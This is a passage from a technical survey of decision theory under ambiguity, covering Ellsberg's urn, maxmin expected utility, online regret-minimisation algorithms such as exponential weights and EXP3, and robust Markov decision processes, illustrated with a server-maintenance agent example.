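Contamination sets can also include priors that nobody finds plausible, because the contaminating part can put all its weight on a single inconvenient state. In 1989 Siva Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the range of conclusions when the contaminating part must have a single peak. But even a natural set can have an implausible least favourable prior. Suppose the agent knows only that a server's response time has drifted by at most 1 in either direction, and measures the drift $X$ with normal error of variance 1. The least favourable prior gives probability 1/2 to a drift of 1 and 1/2 to a drift of −1, which nobody would believe. Its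 Bayes rule estimates the drift as $\tanh X$, so a measurement of 2 gives an estimate of 0.96. By using the limit on the drift, this rule reduces the worst-case risk to about 0.45, compared with 1 for using the measurement itself.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, came to sets of priors from the choices people make. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100:

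| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. No single prior fits both choices. Someone who maximises the chance of winning and prefers red to black must think red more likely than black. Adding the probability of yellow to both sides makes red-or-yellow more likely than black-or-yellow, so this person should prefer red-or-yellow. The usual choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

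In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's postulates in such cases nor wish to. They are troubled by *ambiguity*, uncertainty to which they can attach no single probability. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Ellsberg thought their behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and proposed that they score each bet by a weighted average of its expected payoff under a best guess and its lowest expected payoff over the distributions that remain reasonable. This is the contamination formula again, with payoffs instead of losses. If the best guess is 30 balls of each colour and has a weight of 3/4, black scores $25 against $33 for red, and red-or-yellow scores $58 against $67 for black-or-yellow.

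These choices show that a theory with one prior describes many people badly, but not that those people are right to choose this way. A Bayesian who has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow can give each colour a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

### A weaker independence axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, identified the general conditions on preferences that amount to using the worst prior in a set. They weakened the independence axiom, which separates minimax regret from minimax loss in Stoye's classification. Their weaker axiom, *certainty-independence*, applies only when the third option, which may replace the agent's choice, gives the same outcome in every state.

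The restriction matters because an option that varies with the state can act as a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains. Under full independence, an agent that is indifferent between the two bets must also be indifferent between either bet and the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead adopt Milnor's condition on mixtures of equally good options, which they call *uncertainty aversion*. This condition allows the agent to prefer the coin toss.

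The remaining assumptions are more familiar. The agent can rank all options consistently, its preferences are continuous, and it likes an option at least as much as another if it likes the outcome at least as much in every state. The theorem says that an agent satisfies all these conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of priors such that it weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

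$$\min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C} E_P[u(g)].$$

Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine $C$ uniquely. The proof in Gilboa and Schmeidler uses separating hyperplanes, as the proof of the complete class theorem did. For each option, a hyperplane gives a prior under which that option's expected utility equals the value the agent assigns it, and every other option's expected utility is at least the value the agent assigns to that other option. $C$ is built from these priors. With full independence, the same prior would work for every option, and the model would reduce to ordinary expected utility.

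The theorem recovers $C$ from preferences, so $C$ may differ from the set of priors that the evidence supports. An agent that acts as if $p$ could be as high as 0.3 may have poor records, or good records and a cautious designer. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) set out to separate lack of evidence from caution.

### Averaging over priors

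In their model, the agent gives each prior $\pi$ a weight $\mu(\pi)$ for how likely it is to be the right one. It computes an option's expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function $\varphi$ to the results, and averages them:

$$V(f)=E_\mu\Big[\varphi\big(E_\pi[u(f)]\big)\Big]$$

The weights represent beliefs, and the shape of $\varphi$ represents the attitude to ambiguity. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If $\varphi$ is concave, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot from prior to prior. With losses, the curve bends the other way, and squaring is a simple choice. Suppose the server agent gives a weight of 0.8 to $p=0.05$ and 0.2 to $p=0.3$:

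| Rule | Average loss at 0.05 | Average loss at 0.3 | Weighted average | Weighted average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ask only on an alarm | 0.87 | 2.22 | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| Always ask | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.20 | 10.28 |

An agent that is neutral toward ambiguity merges the two priors into one, $p=0.1$, and always runs the job. An agent that has the same beliefs but squares the losses asks when there is an alarm. As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-prior rule.

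A Bayesian would object that an agent who can put weights on priors should merge them into one. Klibanoff and colleagues reply with the example of a manager who consults several experts. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that one expert is the best informed, but treats that 20% with more caution than the known odds of a lottery because it is a much vaguer guess. They grant that it is debatable whether such caution is rational. Their model also requires more of the agent than Γ-minimax does, since someone who couldn't choose a prior must now choose weights over priors.

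The smooth model evaluates options by expected utility under each prior, which excludes some measures used in practice. Banks, for example, must calculate *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, show that averaging this measure over priors rewards ambiguity. For "always run", the average loss over the worst fifth of outcomes is 2.5 if $p=0.05$ and 10 if $p=0.3$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these average 4, whereas the loss under the merged prior of 0.1 is 5. A bank could therefore lower its measured risk by claiming to be less sure which prior is right.

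Their remedy, which they proposed in October 2026, is to turn the weights into a set of priors and then evaluate the worst case over the set. They call the conversion an *ambiguity iron*. In the version they develop, a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 represents aversion to ambiguity. When there are two states, the upper end of the set is the average of $p$ over the highest $1-\beta$ share of the agent's belief, and the lower end is the average over the lowest $1-\beta$ share. If all values of $p$ are equally likely, this gives the interval

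$$\left[\frac{1-\beta}{2},\ \frac{1+\beta}{2}\right].$$

For the server agent with weights 0.8 and 0.2, $\beta=0.5$ gives a range from 0.05 to 0.15. The upper end is above 3/23, so the agent asks on an alarm. If $\beta$ were below about 0.38, the agent would run every time. As data accumulate and the belief concentrates on one prior, the set shrinks to a point. The model shows how a set of priors should change with evidence, which Γ-minimax does not specify, but someone still has to choose $\beta$. Van Oosten and Wang illustrate the model with portfolios of two hypothetical assets, so its usefulness outside finance is unclear.

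### An agent that breaks its own plan

The main objection to choosing by the worst prior is that the agent may make a plan, observe something it knew it might observe, and then want to abandon the plan. In an example based on Ellsberg's urn, someone draws a ball and will announce only whether it is yellow. The agent wins $100 if it is yellow and must bet on red or black if it isn't.

Before the announcement, planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on black-or-yellow, which has a 2/3 chance of winning. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on red-or-yellow, whose chance of winning could be as low as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

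The agent now learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' theorem. If $b$ of the 60 balls are black, the probability of red is $30/(30+b)$, which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent bets on red.

The plan to bet on black looked safe because the $100 for yellow covered the case in which few balls are black. Once the announcement rules out yellow, the agent no longer counts that protection. A Bayesian with a single prior would not switch, because learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of red and black.

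The switch can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent starts with the plan to bet on red. It pays $10 to change the plan to black, because the guaranteed average payoff rises from $33 to $67. If the ball isn't yellow, it pays another $10 to change back to red. Compared with never changing the plan, the agent ends up $10 poorer if the ball is yellow and $20 poorer otherwise, so the sequence of choices is dominated.

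Not every problem with a set of priors leads to this. In the server job with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.3, the agent still wants to ask after an alarm and run after silence. A change is the worse state under either action, so 0.3 is the worst prior both before and after the observation.

Putting weights on the priors and updating the weights doesn't help either. Suppose the agent uses Van Oosten and Wang's sets with $\beta=0.8$, starts with a uniform belief about the share of the 60 balls that are black, and plans to bet on black. After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the lowest probability in its set is about 0.35 for red and 0.23 for black, so it also switches to red.

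### Keeping the plan, changing the set or accepting the switch

The agent can commit itself to the plan. Wald's theory already compares whole rules chosen before the data arrive, and a Γ-minimax rule in Robbins's sense is one of these. An agent that carries out its rule never pays to change back, but its later actions may look wrong to anyone who considers only the present situation. In the urn example, the agent would bet on black even though, as far as it knows, there may be no black balls. The agent also needs a way to bind itself, which is easier for software running a fixed policy than for a person.

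Another reply is to restrict the set. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the problem disappears if the set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining any probability it allows for an observation with any probabilities it allows after the observation gives a prior that is also in the set. (Robust planning methods rely on a similar condition for sets of transition models.) The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. It allows the probability of yellow to be 0 and the probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow to be 1, but combining these gives a prior under which every ball is red. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to include this prior even though it knows that exactly 30 balls are red.

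With the larger set, a bet on black-or-yellow no longer guarantees any chance of winning, while a bet on red-or-yellow still guarantees 1/3. The agent keeps to its plan to bet on red, but it has given up the preference for black-or-yellow that the theory was meant to accommodate. The right set also depends on what the agent will observe and when, so a new alarm or a different order of tests could require a different set of priors about the same server.

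The agent can also accept that its preferences will change and plan around that. If it foresees that it will bet on red, it won't pay to adopt a plan it is going to abandon, so it avoids the dominated sequence. But it would then pay up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow, because betting on black-or-yellow before the announcement guarantees an average of $67, while waiting leads to the bet on red, which guarantees only $33. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a Bayesian with a single prior, provided that nobody else reacts to it.

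A designer who can fix the whole policy in advance gives up the least by committing to it, because commitment doesn't require false priors or make the agent avoid evidence. Commitment is harder when the agent must replan as it goes, because the agent then has to remember the plan's expected payoff in cases that did not occur. The infra-Bayesian update carries this information forward.

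## 1956–2012: Learning when the environment is an opponent

An agent that faces the same decision every day can learn from its losses, but this helps only if the future resembles the past. An intruder who knows the agent's rule can make sure that it doesn't. In the 1950s the mathematicians David Blackwell and James Hannan showed that repeating the decision still allows a useful guarantee, with no assumption about how the states arise.

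The guarantee concerns *total regret*. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks one of $N$ options, which may be actions or whole decision rules. If option $i$ has loss $\ell_t(i)$ in round $t$ and the agent picks $i_t$, its total regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

Savage's regret compares a single act with the best act for the true state, while total regret compares the agent's choices with the best *fixed* option in hindsight, the one that would have lost least if used in every round. An agent can't expect to match the best option in each round, because against a clever opponent nobody can expect to guess heads or tails correctly more than half the time.

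### Blackwell's theorem and Hannan's strategy

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied games in which the payoff is a list of numbers and a player wants to keep the list inside a chosen set. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an example in which two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the numbers to match. The first player can guarantee a match only after seeing the opponent's number, so the order of moves matters, unlike in von Neumann's theorem. But if they play repeatedly, the first player can name whatever the opponent named in the previous round, and after $T$ rounds the two players' averages differ by at most $1/T$.

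Blackwell proved a general version. He called a set *approachable* if a player can bring the long-run average payoff as close to it as desired, whatever the opponent does. A closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every move the opponent might announce in advance, randomised or not, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in the set.

To apply this to regret, we list the agent's regret for not having used each of the $N$ options, and let the target set be the lists with no positive entry. An agent that knew the probabilities of the next state could pick the best option for them and have no positive expected regret, so the set is approachable. One strategy for approaching it is to pick each option with probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring options whose total is negative. The expected total regret over $T$ rounds is then at most $\sqrt{TN}$,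 so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Hannan reached a similar result independently in 1957. As Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) explain in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, his strategy treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a prior and plays a smoothed version of the Bayes rule for it. Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision* states that the strategy's average regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$ whatever the opponent does. Few people noticed Hannan's paper, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute to its cryptic style, and computer scientists rediscovered the idea in the 1990s.

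Abernethy and colleagues later showed how to convert any algorithm for approaching a set into one for keeping regret low, and vice versa. They used this to build an efficient *calibrated* forecaster, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether such conversions also preserve the speed of convergence. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) extends the equivalence to gradient equilibrium, which requires the average slope of the loss at the agent's choices to go to zero. With squared error, overestimates and underestimates then cancel out, as they do for the player who copies the opponent's last number.

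### Why the agent must randomise

Hannan's smoothing is essential because an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule by predicting its next action and choosing the worst state for it (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995, *Conditional Universal Consistency*).

Suppose in each round the opponent gives a loss of 1 to the option the agent is about to pick and 0 to the other nine. After 10,000 rounds the agent has lost 10,000. The losses of the ten options also add up to 10,000, so the best of them has lost at most 1,000, and the agent's regret is at least 9,000. Randomising prevents this, but only if the opponent has to set the losses before seeing the result of the draw.

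### Exponential weights

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is *exponential weights*, also called Hedge:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick option $i$ with probability $p_t(i)=w_t(i)/W_t$, where $w_t(i)$ is its current weight and $W_t$ is the sum of all the weights.
3. Observe the loss of every option, including those the agent didn't pick.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}$ and return to step 2.

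The *learning rate* $\eta$ determines how fast an option loses weight when it does badly. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. The standard proof, which *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) also uses, bounds the total weight from above and below.

Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best fixed option. After $T$ rounds its weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the sum of all the weights is at least that large. The sum was $N$ at the start, so

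$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ \ge\ -\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

For the other side, let $\hat\ell_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ be the agent's expected loss in round $t$. The sum of the weights changes in that round by the factor $\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. Hoeffding's lemma, which *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) states in general form, limits the average of an exponential of a bounded random quantity. Here it gives

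$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\ \le\ -\eta\,\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over all rounds, with $\hat L$ for the agent's total expected loss, and combining it with the first inequality, we get

$$-\eta L^*-\ln N\ \le\ -\eta\hat L+\frac{\eta^2T}{8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat L-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where

$$\hat L-L^*\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

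With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 a round. Even a million options would raise the bound only to 263. The strategy based on Blackwell's theorem has a bound of 316 with 10 options. An agent that doesn't know $T$ in advance can lower its learning rate as it goes, and *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for this case, or 152. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a simpler bound, twice the 107 above, and notes that the tighter analysis matches a lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

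The server agent can treat its four pure rules, from "always run" to "ask only without an alarm", as the options. For losses up to $L$, the bound is $L$ times as large. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses this version for bidders. The server job has losses up to 10, so over 1,000 jobs the bound is 263, or 0.26 a job. If the server has changed on 5% of the jobs, the best rule is "always run", with an average loss of 0.5, and the agent's expected average is at most 0.76. If it has changed on 30% of them, the best rule is "ask only on an alarm", with an average loss of 2.22, and the agent's expected average is at most 2.48. The agent does nearly as well as a Bayesian who knew how often the server had changed, without needing a prior for that frequency.

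Exponential weights is close to Bayesian updating. Suppose each option is a forecaster, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With $\eta=1$, step 4 is Bayes' theorem, so the weights are proportional to posterior probabilities. An agent that forecasts with the weighted average has a regret of at most $\ln N$.

### When the agent sees only its own loss

Step 3 requires the losses of options the agent did not pick. In the server job, the agent can work these out because the four possible losses are all different, so the one it incurs reveals the state. An agent that sends each job to one of ten servers and learns only how long that server took cannot work out how long the others would have taken. Learning from only the chosen option's loss is called a *bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

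EXP3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, replaces the missing losses with estimates. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it, the agent divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that option, and records zero for the others. It then updates the weights as before. If an option has a loss of 0.6 and the agent picks it one time in five, its estimated loss is 3 in the rounds when it is picked and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6.

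The estimates are correct on average but noisy, especially for options the agent seldom picks. Their squares, weighted by the agent's probabilities, average at most $N$ instead of at most 1. This multiplies the cost of a high learning rate by $N$, and with $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(TN)}$ the bound on expected regret becomes

$$\sqrt{2\,T N\ln N}.$$

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the bandit agent's bound is 679, or 0.068 per round. The agent would need 40 times as many rounds to lower its bound per round to 0.011, the 10,000-round figure for the agent that sees every loss.

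### The worst prior over sequences

Wald had shown that a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior. In *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) proved the corresponding result for total regret, with a prior over whole sequences of states. The lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee equals a Bayesian's expected regret under the worst prior. This Bayesian knows the probability of every sequence and, in each round, picks the option with the lowest expected loss given the past.

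Their proof works backwards from the last round, where the past is fixed and the agent and the opponent play an ordinary one-round game. By the minimax theorem, letting the opponent announce the probabilities of its moves first, and the agent then choose its best reply, doesn't change the game's value. The same swap applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The argument requires a bounded, continuous loss and compact sets of moves on both sides. The loss must also be convex in the agent's choice unless the agent can randomise.

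Two guesses at heads or tails are enough to check the result. Each wrong guess adds 1 to the loss. If the prior is a fair coin, the Bayesian expects to lose 1. The best fixed guess in hindsight loses 0 if the two outcomes agree and 1 if they differ, an average of 0.5, so the Bayesian's expected regret is 0.5. An agent with no prior can instead guess at random in the first round and then repeat whatever came up. If the outcomes agree, it loses 0.5 on average against 0 for the best fixed guess. If they differ, it loses 1.5 on average against 1. Its expected regret is 0.5 for every sequence, the same as the Bayesian's, so the fair coin is the worst prior. For 10,000 guesses the common value is about 40, while the general bound for exponential weights is 59.

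Exponential weights can also find a minimax rule for a one-off problem. The agent plays the algorithm against a simulated Nature that replies to each of the agent's mixtures with the worst prior. The worst-case risk of the average mixture then exceeds the minimax value by at most the regret per round. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, adapted this method to planning problems in which each action affects the agent's later situation. They judged it achievable for small problems but found no useful procedure for large ones.

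### When the best option changes

A steadily shifting environment is not the worst case for total regret. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues describe a quantity that drifts from 0 to 1 over $T$ rounds, with a little random variation. A forecaster who knows the pattern has almost no error, while the best fixed forecast, about 1/2, is off by 1/4 on average. The forecaster's regret is therefore about $-T/4$. The fixed forecast is so easy to beat here that an agent could have zero regret and still forecast badly.

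Fudenberg and Levine make the same criticism using outcomes that alternate between heads and tails. An agent can have low regret while guessing right only half the time, even though the pattern is obvious. They propose sorting the rounds into categories, such as "the last outcome was heads", and keeping regret low within each. This works if the number of categories grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but someone has to choose useful categories.

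*Fixed share*, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, requires only that the best option rarely changes. After each update, the algorithm takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every option's weight and divides the sum equally among all $N$ options. No option's share of the total weight can then fall below $\alpha/N$, so an option that has done badly can recover quickly.

Suppose the alarm is broken, and the server is unchanged for 500 jobs and changed for the next 500. After the first 500 jobs, asking has lost 1,500 more than running. Each later job reduces the gap by 5, so an agent using exponential weights needs about 300 later jobs before it is as likely to ask as to run, whatever its learning rate. An agent using fixed share, tuned for one switch, needs about 35.

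| Behaviour | Total loss over 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|
| Always run | 5,000 |
| Always ask | 4,000 |
| Exponential weights | about 4,100 |
| Fixed share | about 2,700 |
| Run for 500 jobs, then ask | 2,500 |

Fixed share can also be understood as a Bayesian method. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that it is equivalent to running exponential weights over all sequences of options, under a prior that gives each round a small chance of a switch. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, there are about $10^{44}$ sequences with exactly ten switches. Exponential weights over all of these would have a regret bound of 712 against the best of them, but there are too many to weight individually. Fixed share stores only ten weights and has a bound of 723 when the sharing rate is the number of switches divided by $T-1$, as in *Adapting to Non-stationarity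 with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011).

That is nearly seven times the bound for a fixed comparator, and it rises with the number of switches. If the best option changes every ten rounds, the bound is about 5,270, more than half the agent's maximum possible loss, so it guarantees little.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tests fixed share on real data, using it to combine forecasts of how many hard drives will fail at the storage company Backblaze. With a sharing rate of at least $1/T$, the combination beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 log units on quarterly forecasts and by 518 to 527 on yearly ones. (A lead of one log unit means giving the actual outcomes about 2.7 times as much probability.) The narrow ranges suggest that the exact sharing rate hardly mattered. Some of the gain may come from averaging forecasts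 instead of following changes, since a mixture can outscore each of its members even when nothing shifts. The test also doesn't involve an opponent that reacts to the forecasts, because hard drives don't respond to them.

### When the environment reacts

The opponents so far could know the agent's algorithm, but if they also react to its past actions, regret against a fixed option is hard to interpret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret then compares the agent with an impossible alternative, in which the same option is used in every round but the environment still reacts to what the agent actually did.

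Suppose that whenever the agent asks the operator for help, the operator also changes the server before the next job. Otherwise the server is unchanged for the next job. An agent that always asks loses 5 per job. Running without asking would have lost 10 on each changed server, so the agent has no regret. But if the agent had always run without asking, the server would have stayed unchanged and the agent would have lost nothing.

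Exponential weights tends to fall into this trap. When it chooses each action with equal probability, half the jobs meet a changed server, so running loses 5 on average and asking loses 4. The weights then shift towards asking, which makes changed servers more common and running look even worse.

Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by using one fixed option from the start, with the environment reacting to that option. In the example, always asking has a policy regret of about 5 per job.

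They also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reactive opponent. Any algorithm with ten options must pick at least one of them first with a probability of 1/10 or more. The opponent can set every later loss to 1 if the agent started with that option, and to 0 otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's expected loss is then about 1,000 or more, while it would have lost nothing by starting with any other option and sticking with it. Ordinary regret is zero, because all the options have the same loss from the second round on.

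An opponent with a short memory is less dangerous. If the losses depend only on the current action and the last $m$, the agent can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and give its algorithm the average loss of the batch. In the server example, a long batch of running costs at most 10 on the first job and nothing afterwards, so the agent learns that running is better. For EXP3 in batches, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret bound of

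$$(m+1)\,(7N\ln N)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms. With ten options and a memory of one round, this is about 5,050 for 10,000 rounds, which is half of the worst possible loss. For a million rounds it is 0.11 a round. Arora and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible. In 2014 Dekel and three co-authors proved that a bandit agent can't in general beat $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the only reaction is a charge for switching options.

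*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that the two kinds of regret can conflict, so that any play that does well by one measure does badly by the other. A designer who expects the environment to react therefore has to decide which measure matters.

Limited memory is one way to ensure that the agent can recover from early mistakes. Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter showed in 2008 that an agent can eventually learn to act well in reactive environments that permit quick recovery. Later bounds for agents with sets of hypotheses also have to exclude irreversible traps. None of these guarantees ensures that an agent will learn not to delete the only copy of a customer's data, because the first deletion is permanent.

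## 2005–2020: Planning and training against a set of distributions

When some mistakes are permanent, an agent can't safely learn by trying everything. It has to plan with what it knows at the start, which may be only that certain probabilities lie within certain ranges. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the standard worst-case method for this problem to two 2005 works, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the idea back to 1973. Machine-learning researchers later used the same reasoning to train models for data that differ from the training data.

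### Planning for the worst transition probabilities

The usual model of planning over many steps is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent sees its situation, picks an action and receives a reward. The situation and the action determine the probabilities of the next situation. (Planning theorists call a situation a "state", but the agent can observe it, unlike the states in Wald's theory.) A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1.

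In a *robust* Markov decision process the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, only a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ that contains them for each situation $s$ and action $a$. The value $v(s)$ is the highest expected total reward that the agent can guarantee from situation $s$, and it satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

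With a single distribution in each set, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can run a server in two ways. The safe way earns 1 a step for ever, which is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The risky way earns 1.5 a step, but each time there is a probability $q$ that the server breaks down for good and earns nothing more. Its value satisfies $v=1.5+0.9(1-q)v$, so

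$$v=\frac{1.5}{1-0.9(1-q)}.$$

This is 12.7 at $q=0.02$, 10 at about $q=0.056$, and 7.9 at $q=0.1$. If the evidence allows any $q$ from 0.02 to 0.1, the robust agent chooses the safe way. A Bayesian who thought 0.02 and 0.1 equally likely would rather take the risk forever, because the average of 12.7 and 7.9 is 10.3.

To solve the equation, the agent can start with a value of zero everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, so after 50 passes the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value of 10. The result after $n$ passes is also the solution to a problem that ends after $n$ steps. Even at $q=0.1$, the risky way is better when six or fewer steps remain, because a breakdown then destroys little future income, but the safe way is better when seven or more remain.

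The equation doesn't use the agent's experience to narrow the set of possible values of $q$. If an agent ran the server the risky way for 100 steps without a breakdown, it would have good reason to doubt that $q=0.1$, because the chance of such a run at that value is about 1 in 38,000. But 0.1 stays in the set until the designer removes it.

### When Nature's choices are linked

In the robust Bellman equation, Nature is assumed to choose separately for each situation and action, so any combination of allowed choices is also allowed. This assumption is the planning version of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider required of sets of priors, and it lets the agent compute the worst case one step at a time. Grand-Clément shows that if the sets of choices allowed to Nature are also closed, the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation, and it can guarantee the same result whether it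 chooses before or after Nature.

A weaker version of the assumption lets Nature link its choices for different actions within a situation, but not across situations. A Bellman equation still holds, but the agent may now have to randomise. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that randomising conflicts with people's wish for a reliable agent to act the same way whenever it meets the same conditions.

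A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much the assumption matters. At every other step, the agent picks one of two actions. One leads to a payoff of 1 on the next step and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, always picking the good action would be worth 4.74.

| What Nature may do | Highest guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Choose the result of each action separately | 0 |
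| Draw the good action afresh at each choice | 2.37 |
| Fix one good action for ever | 4.29 |

In the first row, Nature can make both actions bad. In the second, the agent tosses a coin each time and gets half the possible total. In the third, it tosses a coin once, sees what happens, and uses the good action from then on. If the designer knows that the third row describes the environment but plans with the first to keep the computation easy, the agent will calculate that no action has any value.

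Dropping the assumption makes the problem hard for two reasons. First, as the third row shows, the agent needs memory, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Second, the worst cases of different situations may be incompatible. If heat makes one server fail and cold makes another fail, the Bellman equation would plan for a server room that is hot and cold at once. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that, in general, an equation of this type gives the right answer only for the two kinds of rectangular set.

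Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors in which a traveller moves between $N$ towns on one-way roads and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road to minimize the traveller's expected discounted total. The probabilities of leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it, which means Nature can't set each town's probabilities independently. Under these constraints, the average time between visits home can't exceed $N$ steps. The expected total is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and Nature can reach that bound only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. A fast way to compute the worst case would also give a fast way to determine whether such a trip exists, and nobody knows a fast general method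 for that.

### Distributions near the training one

Training a predictive model is a one-step problem. The usual method picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* picks those with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions near the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ E_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,X)\big]$$

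This is Γ-minimax with distributions of data in place of priors, and its consequences depend on what "near" means.

A *likelihood-ratio set* limits how far $Q$ may raise or lower the probabilities that $P$ assigns. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=E_Q[\ln(Q/P)]$. Under $Q$, common cases can become rare and rare ones common, but anything with probability zero under $P$ keeps probability zero. A *transport-distance set* limits how far probability must move, on average, to turn $P$ into $Q$. It can therefore include outcomes that never occurred in training, but we have to define the distance between outcomes. This is awkward for photographs, because replacing the sea behind a bird with forest is a large change in pixels, though the bird is the same.

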